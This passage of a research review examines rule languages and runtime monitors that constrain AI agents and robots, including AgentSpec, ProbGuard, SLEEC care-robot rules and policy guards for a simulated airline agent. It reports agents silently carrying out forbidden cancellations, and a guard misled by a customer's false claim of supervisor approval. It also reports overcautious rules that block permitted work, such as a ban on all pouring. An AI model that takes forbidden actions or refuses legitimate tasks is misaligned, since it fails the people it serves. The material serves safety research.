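### Rules drafted by o1

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, write the rules and the code for their predicates. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for code and household tasks, a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples. They then tested its rules on the remaining cases.

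In the code test, o1's rules flagged 87.26% of risky cases. Many of the misses occurred because the rules followed the examples too closely. For example, rules for protecting configuration files sometimes recognised only the files and folders mentioned in the examples.

For the household agent, the paper reports that o1's rules had a precision of 95.56% (the share of alarms that are correct) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm). At that recall, the rules would have missed 29% of the dangers, or about 65 of the 225 dangerous tasks in the test.

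A miss rate that high would make review of the drafts very unreliable, because a missing case gives the expert no text to object to. One guideline was to keep off the stove any object that cannot be heated. o1's code for it did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A safety officer who read the rule's trigger, the predicate's name and the response would find nothing wrong, and would discover the mistake only by reading the Python code or thinking to try a kettle of wine.

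However, the paper has very probably swapped the two labels. Its table of results lists 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases in which the rules intervened, which is the definition of recall. The arithmetic supports the table:

$$\frac{215}{225} = 95.56\%, \qquad \frac{215}{215 + 88} = 70.96\%$$

No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 correct alarms and 88 false ones would give that precision. If those are the counts, o1's rules missed 10 dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 88 safe ones. The abstract of the published conference version, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026), uses the same labels.

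With the correction, the errors are 88 false alarms and 10 misses, so an expert should now expect mostly false alarms from such drafts. These are easier to find than misses, because people notice when a robot refuses a harmless task. One of o1's rules, meant to prevent unsafe results from pouring, banned pouring altogether, so a robot following it would refuse to water the plants. Someone reading the rules would still not see the 10 misses, and an expert who loosened the rules to remove the false alarms might add more misses.

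In the driving test, o1 wrote its rules from the laws alone, without examples of dangerous cases. The rules prevented the violation in 5 of the 8 scenarios. Two failures came from incorrect instructions for traffic lights. In the third, the law limited the car to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. A traffic lawyer could catch that mistake if "fast lane" appeared in the rule itself, but not if it appeared only in a predicate's code.

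### Who wrote the rules and who judged them

Wang and colleagues wrote the code and household rules themselves. They adapted the driving rules from FixDrive, an earlier project involving two of them. They also summarised the household guidelines that o1 used, and decided which flagged programs were harmless. Several of them checked these decisions, but the paper reports no study in which anyone outside the team wrote, read or approved a rule.

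According to the AgentSpec paper, predicates let experts encode what they know about their field, but under its instructions a developer adds a predicate by writing a Python function. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) calls AgentSpec's rules a developer-written specification, which fairly describes how the team produced them. The language may well suit domain experts, since the trigger and the response are fairly plain, but no evidence yet shows that experts can tell a good rule from a bad one by reading it.

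### When two rules fire at once

AgentSpec applies every response of every rule that fires. The paper does not assign priorities to rules, specify the order in which the system applies them, or describe a search for conflicts. It also reports no test of two rules firing together.

Overlap between rules often does little harm. If one rule asks the user about payments outside the family and another asks about payments over $1,000, a large payment to a stranger would produce two questions instead of one. If one rule asks the user and another stops the agent, the agent stops even if the user approves.

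The order of the rules matters when one stops the agent and another runs a predefined action. Suppose a robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and one rule turns off the stove and another stops the robot. If the stove rule runs first, the robot halts with the stove off. If the stop rule runs first, the outcome is unclear. The paper describes stopping as an immediate halt, which would leave the stove on. Its formal definition, however, adds the second action after the stop and ends a run only if the last action is a stop, so the robot would turn off the stove and then carry on with its task.

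Rules can also conflict. The rule that o1 wrote against collisions makes the car brake hard whenever an obstacle is within five metres. Another driving rule is meant to keep the car from stopping in the fast lane for an obstacle and staying there. A car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle in the fast lane could trigger both. The researchers' own collision rule is less crude. When the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres, it adjusts the distances at which the car follows, yields, overtakes and stops. But the language cannot check whether a collision rule is compatible with the fast-lane rule, because that depends on knowledge of driving.

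### Warnings before a breach

A rule against collisions is of little use if it fires too late for the car to brake. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is meant to predict breaches early enough to prevent them. Three of its four authors also designed AgentSpec.

ProbGuard's main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No single step breaks the rule, but the danger grows while the robot is away. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". Each combination of true and false values is a state. It counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability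 of that change is 31/184, or about 17%.

Recordings can miss rare but possible moves, so the system adds a small number α to the count of every move that makes sense. If nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ the number of all moves from state i, and kᵢ the number of states that could sensibly follow i, the estimated probability is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

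A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run starting in the current state never becomes unsafe. The monitor intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold θ. For example, if θ = 0.9, a robot that plans to leave the stove on and has an 86% chance of staying safe receives a warning in its prompt.

ProbGuard tests its method on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older model. It compares stopping the agent with adding a warning to its prompt and letting it plan again.

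| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and replan | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to half as many unsafe runs as stopping it at a low threshold, and the agent completed about as many tasks. The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent finished only about one task in ten.

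In the driving tests, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the breach, but at the threshold that produced it (θ = 0.7), the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven warnings at that setting came less than a second ahead, including one at 0.01 seconds, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run.

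The method has a mathematical guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one, given enough recorded runs. For the household tasks, the full guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but the researchers used 30 for each task. The figures are therefore evidence of how the monitor performed in these tests, but the guarantee does not cover them.

The ProbGuard paper criticises AgentSpec for needing hand-written rules and extensive knowledge of each field. It reports that ProbGuard used about 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than AgentSpec, but gives no figures comparing how much harm the two systems prevented. ProbGuard also needed 200 to 250 lines of Python for each field, and the paper assumes that domain experts will define what counts as unsafe.

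That definition again depends on predicates. If none of them records whether the pan on the stove contains water or oil, ProbGuard treats both as the same state and gives them the same chance of staying safe. A cook would know that oil is far more dangerous, but would have to read the list of predicates to notice that the monitor doesn't distinguish the two.

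## Care-robot rules written by lawyers and ethicists

An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist helped write the rules in this case, whereas researchers or language models wrote nearly all the rules in the earlier cases. The rules are in SLEEC, a small language for robots and other systems that deal with people, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that its rules are meant to protect. Software can check a set of SLEEC rules for conflicts and some kinds of loophole before any robot runs them.

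### From autonomy to a rule about assent

A SLEEC rule pairs an event with a required response, usually with a deadline: *when* the smoke alarm sounds, *then* call for help *within* two minutes. The writer can add exceptions with *unless* and a fallback for a missed deadline with *otherwise*. Conditions refer to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is busy. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one.

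Calinescu and colleagues show how to get from a principle to a rule, using a prototype home robot called ALMI. It helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The project chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The steps are roughly these:

1. List what the robot can sense and do. ALMI can detect a person on the floor and call emergency support.
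2. Choose the principles at stake, such as autonomy, a person's right to make their own decisions.
3. Find a proxy, which is something concrete that stands for the principle. A robot cannot check "autonomy", but it can check whether the user assents to a call.
4. Match the proxy to a capability. Here, voice recognition supplies a measure called *humanAssents*.
5. Ask how each of the robot's abilities could offend against the principle, and write a rule to prevent it.

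If no workable combination of rules and abilities emerges, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot, and they count that as a good outcome. For ALMI, they print these three rules (some event names are shorter here):

```
R1  when MealTime then Inform within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater

R2  when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes

R3  when Fall then CallHelp within 4 minutes
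    unless (not humanAssents)
    then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

Under R3, the robot must normally call for help within four minutes of a fall. If the person does not assent, the exception instead forbids the robot from calling for four minutes.

### A fall, then a smoke alarm

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not want the robot to call anyone. At minute 1, the smoke alarm goes off.

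```
minute               0     1     2     3     4     5
                     fall  alarm
R3: call forbidden   |=======================|
R2: call required          |===========|
```

R2 requires a call by minute 3, and R3 forbids one until minute 4 has passed, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does. More generally, let F be the length of the ban, D the deadline after an alarm, and a the time from the fall to the alarm. The robot has no permitted moment to call if

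$$[a,\, a + D] \subseteq [0,\, F], \quad \text{that is, if} \quad 0 \le a \le F - D$$

With F = 4 and D = 2, any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a conflict. An alarm at minute 3 does not, because the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call before minute 5. (The paper's prose gives the ban as three minutes, but the printed rule has four.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This makes F − D negative, so no alarm after the fall can cause the conflict. In the example, the robot waits for the first minute to pass and calls before minute 3.

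However, the alarm may come before the fall. Suppose it sounds, and 90 seconds later the user falls and refuses a call. If the robot has not called yet, R2 gives it 30 more seconds to call, but the shortened ban on calling lasts 60. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait.

Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm override the ban on calling when they describe how the robot would enforce the rules. This would settle both cases. But the printed rules don't include the override, so a lawyer who approved them would not have approved the override, or even known about it.

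### An unconscious person cannot assent

R3 has a worse fault. It forbids the robot from calling for help when a person is unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent and *humanAssents* is therefore false.

Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restriction because, they say, the robot can never call for help when a person is unresponsive. As printed, however, the rule's ban ends after four minutes. The robot may then call, but it never has to, because the exception has replaced the original duty.

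The repair adds a measure for whether the person responds, along with the shorter ban:

```
R3'  when Fall then CallHelp within 4 minutes
     unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
     then not CallHelp within 1 minute
```

An unconscious person no longer meets the exception, so the robot has to call within four minutes. The rule now requires an ability the robot did not have. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained network to check for a response.

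The rules still leave a gap because SLEEC reads the measures when the event occurs. If the user falls, says "no, don't call anyone", and faints two minutes later, the exception has already applied, and no rule requires the robot to call unless it reports a second fall. A nurse would probably think of this case sooner than a logician, but would need to know when the robot reads its measures to see that the rule fails.

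### What "unless" does and does not forbid

The word "unless" looks like ordinary English, which makes its exact meaning easy to miss. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use this rule for a robot that helps people to dress:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

In SLEEC, an exception without a response of its own only cancels the duty. If the user is undressed, the robot no longer has to open the curtains, but it still may, although most people would read the exception as a ban. To make it one, the writer has to add "then not OpenCurtain", with a time limit. Timing is a problem here too, because a user who is dressed when making the request may be undressed when the curtains open 20 minutes later.

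Several exceptions in a row are harder still. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use a variant of SLEEC for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises. One rule, in slightly simpler words, is:

```
IF the patient is not exercising THEN wait 1 minute and show the next exercise
UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions IN WHICH CASE give encouragement
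UNLESS the robot has already given encouragement IN WHICH CASE ask how to go on
UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems
       IN WHICH CASE suspend the session AND alert the nurse
```

Suppose a patient stops early because of pain and has not yet been encouraged. In Calinescu and colleagues' version of the language, the outermost exception that is true decides the response, so the robot alerts the nurse. In De Sanctis and colleagues' version, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true, so the robot encourages the patient to carry on. In this version, if the patient has finished the repetitions and is in pain, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.

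De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever somebody lost motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. That may be sensible, but a nurse who reads the last exception would reasonably expect an alert in all these cases.

### Turning each flaw into a search

Feng and colleagues' software, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and asks a solver whether certain runs can exist. Let L(R) be the set of runs that obey all the rules in R, and L(F) the set of runs that contain some declared situation F. For most flaws, the solver only has to find out whether

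$$\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(F) = \emptyset$$

The choice of F and R determines which flaw it looks for.

| Flaw | The solver looks for a run that | The flaw exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Outright conflict | obeys every rule and triggers the rule in question | there is no such run |
| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules and breaks the rule in question | there is no such run |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and achieves a declared purpose | there is no such run |
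| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and contains a declared harm | there is such a run |

Rules are insufficient when they leave a loophole, and a solver can find it. For the curtain rule, someone could declare the harm "exists OpenCurtain and underDressed". The solver would then produce a run in which the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user without breaking the rule, so whoever declares the harm does not have to guess how the robot might get round the rules.

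Rules that are harmless on their own can be too restrictive together. If a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of that call, it will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall. If someone has declared that it should be able to stay for at least 30 minutes, the solver reports that the rules make this impossible.

Some conflicts arise only in certain situations, like the one between the fall and the smoke alarm. A search for one run that obeys both rules would miss them, as it did with the contracts for customer-service agents. The solver has to find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues simplify this search by looking for a moment when one rule requires an event and other rules forbid it for all the remaining time. Every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses some that develop through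 a chain of later events.

### Checking two rules at a time or all of them

An older tool, SLEEC-TK, translates the rules into a formal language for timed processes and compares them in pairs. That is enough to find the conflict between R2 and R3, but not this one, from Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*:

```
when A then B within 5 hours
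when B then C within 5 hours
when A then not C within 10 hours
```

If A happens, a robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, because the first two together require C by hour 10 and the third forbids C until then. LEGOS-SLEEC can find this conflict because it checks all the rules together.

The order of repairs also matters, because a conflict between rules can hide a loophole. If the rules make it impossible for A to happen lawfully, the solver will never find a lawful run in which A is followed by harm, so it will report no loophole there. The loophole may appear once someone resolves the conflict. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend fixing conflicts first, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancy last.

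### From a proof back to the words of a rule

A solver's proof that no run exists is unreadable for most lawyers, so LEGOS-SLEEC uses it to highlight the parts of the rules that cause the problem. Suppose one rule requires a call within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires a call within 20 minutes of a fall at night. To test whether the night rule is redundant, the solver looks for a run that obeys the general rule and breaks the night rule:

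1. Breaking the night rule requires a fall at some time t, at night, and no call up to t + 20.
2. Obeying the general rule requires a call by t + 10.
3. These two requirements contradict each other, so no such run exists and the night rule is redundant.

The contradiction depends on the fall, the call and the two deadlines, not on the time of day. The software tracks which words produced which pieces of logic, so it can highlight the fall, the call and the deadlines in both rules and leave "at night" unmarked.

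For insufficiency, the solver has found a run, so there is no such proof and the software displays the run instead. For a conflict that arises only in some situations, the software displays the situation and the clauses that conflict in it.

### Event names that mean nothing to the solver

The solver treats names as arbitrary labels. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of two rules for a low battery, one requiring the robot to mute its notifications and the other requiring it to send the user a warning. A muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but the solver reports no conflict because it treats muting and warning as unrelated events.

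The case of the unconscious user raises the same difficulty. A solver treats *humanAssents* and *userResponsive* as independent facts, so it will include runs in which an unconscious person agrees to a call unless someone first states that an unresponsive person cannot assent.

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4, since superseded, suggest such relations, such as that two events exclude each other or that one always comes first. A philosopher helped choose the terms for these relations. The model tended to suggest relations that did not exist, and its confidence scores were useless. A program removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and the people who wrote the rules then judged the rest. This is a good use of domain experts, because judging whether a robot can warn someone while muted takes knowledge of robots and users but no training in logic.

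### Nine case studies and 233 rules

The largest test of the language is Feng, Townsend and colleagues' evaluation from 2024. The nine systems in it included ALMI, the dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a monitor for drivers' attention. Eight people wrote 233 rules for them: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. For each system, one or two technical participants worked with one to four non-technical ones. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the solver. It needed less than a minute for each system and found the following:

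| Flaw | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outright conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The real flaws in this table add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The difference equals the number of false alarms, so the researchers may have subtracted those twice. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports 40 flaws in what appears to be the same set of rules.

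By any of these counts, careful people had missed a lot. The lack of outright conflicts suggests manual review catches rules that always clash. Each conflict it missed involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 to 33. A person can hardly check all such combinations by hand.

All nine rule sets were insufficient in some way. The participants often had to discuss at length whether a behaviour was harmful, for example whether patients should be able to disconnect their health sensors. In six cases they decided that the declared harm had been too general and their rules were fine. An engineer should not make that decision alone and cannot leave it to a solver.

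The participants then repaired the flaws in the same sessions. Of the changes they made to rules, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. They also had to define 15 new events or measures, which the system would need to be able to detect or carry out. They set aside one problem as too complex. The paper lists repairs for 63 flaws, which matches neither of its other totals.

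All eight participants were authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the software's developers, but the developers were present in the sessions. The study had no comparison group, and none of the participants was a nurse or care worker. A lawyer and an ethicist can bring knowledge of law and ethics that engineers lack, but they may not know that patients often refuse help out of embarrassment. The study is good evidence that people outside engineering can write SLEEC rules with engineers beside them, and that a solver finds faults they missed, but it does not show that a ward's staff could write the rules by themselves.

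Several of these papers describe the SLEEC language as accessible to people without technical training, but none of the studies here measured how often such people correctly judge what a SLEEC rule allows. People did badly at judging what temporal logic rules allow, even when they read the rules in English.

### Explaining a conflict to the people who have to fix it

SLEEC-TK's checker reports a conflict as a sequence of events. In one example, a user falls, the robot reads the emergency level twice, and then "tock", which stands for a unit of time, repeats until the end. The output does not show which rules clash or why.

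In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave a language model such output, the rules and a description of the robot. The model had to describe the situation, name the clashing rules and suggest two repairs. Two small groups, with members from fields such as law, ethics and psychology, each had 25 minutes to fix four faults that the researchers had planted.

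| System | Help | Faults fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | None | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (ran out) |
| Care robot | Language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes |
| Forest drone | None | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (ran out) |
| Forest drone | Language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes |

Both groups used the language model first and then worked without it, so practice cannot explain why they did better with it. However, there are only four results from two groups, and the only measures were speed, the number of attempts and the number of faults fixed. One repair the model could suggest was "remove rule", which resolves a conflict between two rules by deleting either one. A lawyer who accepts that suggestion may end up with a consistent set of rules that no longer protects the patient.

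*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) improved the solver's reports. Participants in the earlier evaluation had complained that the software did not point out typing errors or missing definitions, and that its reports listed every measure at every moment. The new version checks the text as people write it and shows only the measures that matter. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried both versions, on different systems. With the new one, they resolved conflicts 23% to 60% faster and insufficiencies 27% to 62% faster. Autocomplete accounted for part of the gain, and differences between the systems may also have contributed.

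Insufficiency remained the harder problem. A conflict report shows which clauses clash, but a loophole often exists because a rule is missing, and software cannot highlight a missing rule. The new version instead lists existing rules that mention the same events. This helped when it listed three rules but much less when it listed nine, because participants then had to read through them much as before.

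### Rules on a running robot

In 2026, De Sanctis and colleagues enforced SLEEC rules while a system was running. Their software monitors the robot's sensors, works out which rules apply and overrides the robot's plan with the response those rules require. In 750 simulated situations with random conditions, it always selected the required response, taking less than a tenth of a second on average. The expected responses followed the researchers' own reading of "unless", so the test shows that the software applies that reading correctly, but not whether a nurse would read the rules the same way.

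They demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which did not yet support time limits. A conflict that depends entirely on timing, such as the one between the fall and the smoke alarm, could not have come up in that demonstration.

The researchers wrote the nine rules themselves. The "domain experts" who reviewed them were four computer science academics who had published on SLEEC, the rule language, but were not experts in rehabilitation. Their feedback did improve the rules. For example, one pointed out that a patient might want the door closed for privacy even when the room is too warm, so the robot now asks before leaving it open.

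### Harms that nobody declared

A solver can find a loophole only if someone has declared the harm. De Sanctis and colleagues' system assumes that its rules are complete, so it counts the robot as behaving ethically whenever no rule applies. If the rules are incomplete, the software cannot distinguish a harmless situation from a harmful one that nobody thought of. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on interviews with experts to reduce the risk. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

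Declaring a harm also requires a language with the measures to express it. Before the repair to R3, ALMI had no measure for whether a person responds, so nobody could have declared "an unresponsive person gets no help" without first noticing that the measure was missing.

### Choosing which value gives way

Finding a conflict between two values does not settle which should prevail. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a body-sensor network that monitors patients' health. LEGOS-SLEEC found that the rules conflicted if a patient switched from full to partial tracking while being monitored outdoors. The system had to stop to respect the new choice, but the monitoring rule required it to continue.

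Two requirements engineers and the engineer responsible for the system met to resolve this. The system's engineer said switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The three engineers removed the restriction on outdoor tracking and added measures to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. That may be a reasonable compromise, but no patient, doctor or lawyer took part. A patient who wanted the tracking to stop might not accept anonymous tracking.

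People who agree on a rule may disagree about its purpose. One rule from De Sanctis and colleagues stops the robot from sharing medical data without the patient's consent. One reviewer saw this as compliance with the law, and two saw it as protection of the patient's autonomy. If the law stopped requiring consent, only the second reason would still support the rule.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose handling ethical dilemmas with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits conditions such as "the user is distressed", which rarely have a sharp boundary. But someone still has to decide how much distress justifies overriding a refusal.

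### No test yet on a learned agent in use

None of these studies measured how often a learned agent in everyday use breaks SLEEC rules, or how much work it still completes when software enforces them. Calinescu and colleagues show how to check a design. In their example, engineers let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. A verification program found a run in which the call came five minutes after the fall, although R3 allows only four. But the program checked a diagram of the robot's intended behaviour. A trained controller has no such diagram, and anyone who drew one would have to show that it matches the controller's behaviour.

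Enforcement at runtime avoids this problem because the software needs information only about what the robot senses and can do. It still depends on learned components, since trained networks would supply measures such as *humanAssents* and *userResponsive*. If speech recognition mistakes "now" for "no" when a user is on the floor, the robot will follow R3' exactly and not make the call.

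## An airline's written policy, followed as text and compiled into code

The easiest way to make an agent follow rules is to paste the staff manual into its prompt. Researchers have closely studied the 167-line manual for the simulated airline in τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark used to test Agent-C. Several teams have turned parts of this manual into code, so agents that only read the rules can be compared with agents whose software enforces them.

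### A cancellation that should have failed

Much of the manual consists of prohibitions. The agent may not change the number of passengers in a booking, remove checked bags, or change the flights on a basic-economy ticket. It may cancel a booking only if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. If any flight in the booking has already flown, the agent must refuse and transfer the customer to a person. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes".

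The airline part of the benchmark has 50 tasks. An agent gets credit for a task only if the airline's database ends up in the right state and the agent passes any checks on what it told the customer. In 24 tasks, the customer wants something the manual forbids, so the agent should refuse. In the other 26, it should take the required steps and then make a change.

The airline's cancellation tool checks only that a booking exists before marking it as cancelled, whatever the ticket. The manual contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the manual's rules. A forbidden cancellation therefore produces no error, and the agent can truthfully report that it has cancelled the booking. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of one agent's failures were silent in this way. By contrast, the tools in the benchmark's online shop reject many forbidden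 requests with an error, so the agent can try something else.

### Models that only read the manual

When Kang and colleagues gave three models the manual as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed an average of 81.5% of the tasks per attempt and 72% in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 70% and 48%, and GPT 5.4 completed 64% and 46%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Claude's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had been equally likely to fail at every task, it would have succeeded four times in a row at only about 44% of them (0.815⁴), but it did so at 72%. An airline could not expect to fix these failures by letting the agent try again, and it would not know when to retry, because a silent failure looks like a success.

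GPT 5.4 had more trouble completing permitted tasks than refusing forbidden ones. It completed only 5 of the 26 permitted tasks in all four attempts, but correctly refused 18 of the 24 forbidden tasks in all four.

### Four checks in Python

The cancellation rule fits into a few lines of code. In outline:

```
before cancelling booking b:
    if any flight in b has flown:                  refuse
    if the customer made b in the last 24 hours,
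       or the airline cancelled the flight,
       or b is business class,
       or b has insurance that covers the reason:  allow
    otherwise:                                     refuse
```

Reddy and colleagues wrote checks for this rule and three others, which cover baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records the agent has not read. Each check inspects the proposed tool call and the database, then either allows the call or returns a reason for refusing it.

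GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, completed 42.0% of the tasks with the checks and 29.6% without them. Repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

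Refusing actions helps an agent complete tasks in this benchmark because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database permanently wrong, and blocking it means the task can still succeed. The checks also protect against lies. In one task, the customer gives a false account to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16, because the check uses the booking date in the database rather than the customer's account.

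The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution, which lists the changes a correct agent makes. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, none of which appeared in the reference solutions. The baggage check refused 42 calls, and 40 of them (95%) were changes that a correct agent should have made. That check was built on the free baggage allowance, a small table based on the customer's membership level and cabin, which looks like the easiest part of the manual to turn into code.

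An agent can still fail a task after a check correctly refuses a call. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, because the researchers preferred missing a violation to blocking a call needlessly.

### What a check has to see

Kang and colleagues split the manual into 43 requirements and asked whether a program could judge each one from the arguments of a single tool call. They concluded that a program could not judge 29 of them this way. There are two different obstacles behind those 29, and their labels can be used to separate the two.

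| What the check must see | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed call | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| Earlier lookups or the database | 10 | A basic-economy booking cannot change flights |
| The conversation | 19 | The agent must ask whether the customer wants insurance |

For the basic-economy rule, the proposed call contains a booking number and new flights but not the class of the existing ticket, which code can look up in the database. The insurance rule is harder to check because the booking call and the database can be identical whether or not the agent offered insurance. Ordinary code with access to the database can check about 24 of the 43 requirements. The researchers did the labelling by hand and consider three of the 29 debatable.

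They also express the cost of not seeing the conversation as a formula. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that happened before it, and Y a variable that is 1 if the call complies and 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability that the call complies, given both H and A. A guard that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1. The smallest average squared error it can achieve is

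$$\min_g\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - g(A))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\bigr]$$

The first term is the error that remains even when a guard has all the information. The second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose customers said "yes" before half of a set of identical bookings. Then p is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so the first term is zero and the second is 1/4. A guard that ignores the history can do no better on these bookings than answering "50%" every time.

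### Checks that read the conversation

PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own system, uses a second language model to check each change to a booking before it is made. This model reads the whole conversation, the manual and a checklist for the tool being called, then allows the call or reports the missing step to the agent. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks completed in all four attempts with PolicyGuard and with ToolGuard, a set of Python checks that have no access to the conversation.

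| Agent | Manual only | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents correctly refused all 24 forbidden tasks in every attempt. ToolGuard blocked legitimate changes, so the share of permitted tasks that Claude completed reliably fell from 50% to 19%. The difference came from access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version of their checker, success on the permitted tasks fell from 26% of runs to none.

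A checker that reads conversations can also be misled by false claims in them. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of forbidden tasks that GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard reliably refused fell from 24 to 21, still more than the 18 it refused without a checker. Strictly enforcing a model's judgement in software can also do harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a test in which an agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due. Blocking every action that a model judged not to be due lowered one agent's score from 0.63 to 0.55, because most of the blocked actions were due.

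Ordinary code can also draw on the conversation if someone supplies a predicate that reads it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translated the airline and retail manuals into Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts, and enforced the result with a system called FORGE. The airline manual forbids the agent to add checked bags that the customer did not request. Their rule blocks any booking that includes bags unless a predicate called `UserRequestedBags` is true, so its accuracy depends on how that predicate is computed. Kang and colleagues report that the airline rules published with an earlier version of the system computed such predicates by searching the messages for listed keywords. A keyword search might miss a customer's mention of "two suitcases" or count "no bags, thanks" as a request. Even so, FORGE raised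 average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, across three models from different companies.

### Forty-five rules in Lean

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted rules from the airline, retail and telecom manuals, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines. The airline needed 14 of the rules and almost half of the lines. LeanGuard, the finished system, decides each proposed call as follows:

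$$\text{allow} \iff \text{a permit applies} \,\land\, \text{all requirements hold} \,\land\, \text{no ban applies} \,\land\, \text{no check fails to run}$$

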